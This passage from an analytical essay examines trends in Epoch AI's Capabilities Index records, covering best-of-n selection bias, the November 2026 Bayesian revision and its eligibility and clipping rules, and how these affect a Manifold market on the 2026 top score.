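The September table fits this reading well. OpenAI set 10 of the 13 reasoning records, and those 10 alone rise by 14.1 points a year. Anthropic's own records rise by 12.5 points a year from Claude 2, in July 2023, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and by 18.9 from there to Claude Fable 5. The rate increased by half rather than doubling, but the later figure rests on six models in eight months. Some people attribute Anthropic's recent pace to AI helping to build AI. But if OpenAI went through a similar change a year earlier, when its agents were much weaker, both changes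 could be explained by the same training methods, with Anthropic adopting them later.

### The best of several noisy scores

Every frontier has a further bias that comes from choosing the highest score. A measured score is the model's true ability plus some error, and the model that comes first among equals is usually one with a lucky error. If n models have the same true ability μ, and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score is on average

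E(best of n) = μ + c(n)σ, with c(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that one error, measured in standard deviations, is below x. The integrand is x times the probability that one of the n errors equals x and the rest are lower.

| Number of equal entries | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
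| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

An entry can be a separate model or another setting of the same model. The bias also lasts because F(t) never decreases, so a lucky record stands until a later model beats it.

Treating the highest score as the state of the art could overstate it considerably, because scores contain measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 index points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. With errors of that size, the highest score among ten equally capable models would be 3 points too high on average, equal to about two and a half months of progress.

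The bias affects the slope only if the number of close competitors or the size of the errors changes. The number of close competitors seems to have changed little. Just before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, three models were within 1.5 points of the top score (o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini). In August 2026 there were four (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol).

The errors, however, have grown. The interval for o1 is 2.8 points wide, less than half the width of Fable 5's. If each of those groups consisted of equally able models, the expected excess would have risen from 0.7 points to 2.0 between the two dates, which would add about 0.9 points a year to the slope. This is an upper limit because some of the error is shared. Models from 2024 and 2025 fix both ends of the ECI's scale, so the recent models share some uncertainty about how far they are from those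 fixed points. A shared error moves them all together and doesn't change their order.

Errors in capability estimates tend to grow near the top of a benchmark's range, because the score hardly changes there as models improve. *a benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of the hardest FrontierMath problems. A score of 50% would place an AI system at 161.6 on the ECI, give or take 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. Records come from the strongest systems, whose scores are also closest to the maximum, so harder benchmarks would reduce this bias more than a stricter eligibility rule.

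### The November revision and the newest models

Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduces the new version, which produces a range of plausible values for every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the central scores moved by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The revision therefore gives no reason to think that the slopes above are badly wrong, although an average change of one point could still alter them if scores moved in opposite directions for old and new models.

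The new method also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A tracker could use these probabilities instead of counting any higher score as a record. If it required 90% confidence, Astra and Opus 5.5 would count as tied.

The revision came with a stricter eligibility rule. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments that put the benchmarks on a common scale. Previously, four scores of any size were enough. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model is expected to score in that range when its ECI is within ln 9 / α of the benchmark's difficulty, where α is the benchmark's slope.

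| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | ECI range with expected scores of 10–90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 134.9 to 155.9 |
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 117.9 to 172.9 |

The rule makes sense because a score near 0% or 100% gives little information about ability. But it excludes benchmarks from the count just as the best models master them. If new tests don't get harder fast enough, the strongest model could go without an ECI for a while, and the measured frontier would stay flat even though progress had continued.

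Perfect scores also cause a problem because the new method describes scores with a beta distribution, which can't handle exactly 0 or 1. Epoch AI therefore replaces a score of 100% with 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) argues that this choice affects the results. This is plausible because the beta formula includes the logarithm of one minus the score, which is −6.9 at 99.9% but −4.6 at 99%, so the cut-off affects how much a perfect score counts. Any distortion would be largest for recent models, which get the most perfect scores, so it would affect the slope of the trend as well as its level.

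The newest models have a much larger effect than the new method. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and scored 174, five points above the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169. The September trend line gives 167.9 for that day, with the top of the 90% band at 173.9. Fable 5.2 is therefore about five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the band.

Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 earlier records raises the slope from 14.2 to 15.6 points a year. Without the Pro tiers, the same addition raises it from 13.2 to 15.0. Both new slopes are rough, because they mix scores from two versions of the index and leave out the records between June and November. Still, this one release changed the slope more than any rule in the earlier table did, and it reduced the effect of the Pro tiers from 1.0 points a year to 0.6. The eligibility rule matters less when an ordinary model is well ahead of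 everything else. Bogaart and colleagues describe Fable 5.2's score as one data point. Because the slope depends so much on that point, it could fall again if the next record is slow to arrive.

### A forecast that depends on the rules

In Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, people bet on score ranges, most of them five points wide. The market resolves to the highest score Epoch AI has reported as of 31 December 2026.

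Extending the September line gives a forecast of 169.9 for that date. The forecast is 168.3 without the Pro tiers, 168.9 with o3 dated to its announcement, and 167.3 with both changes. All four forecasts are between 165 and 170, so these rules would not have changed the bet. Fable 5.2 has already scored above all four forecasts, so 165 to 170 is the wrong answer unless Epoch AI lowers that score considerably.

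The rules matter more now that the leading score, Fable 5.2's 174, is about one point below the top of the 170 to 175 range. The market's result depends on the latest official scores, even if Epoch AI changes its method, and scores can shift without a new model. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, and its November score was three points higher. A similar rise for Fable 5.2 would move the winning answer to the 175 to 180 range. If the meaning of the scores changed, the person resolving the market could adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous.

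Eligibility could also decide the outcome. Manifold's earlier question on ARC-AGI resolved to "no" because OpenAI's most expensive run didn't count. An internal model without a published ECI can't win this market, however capable it is. A stronger model released in the last days of December would count only if Epoch AI had four usable scores for it and published the result before the year ended.
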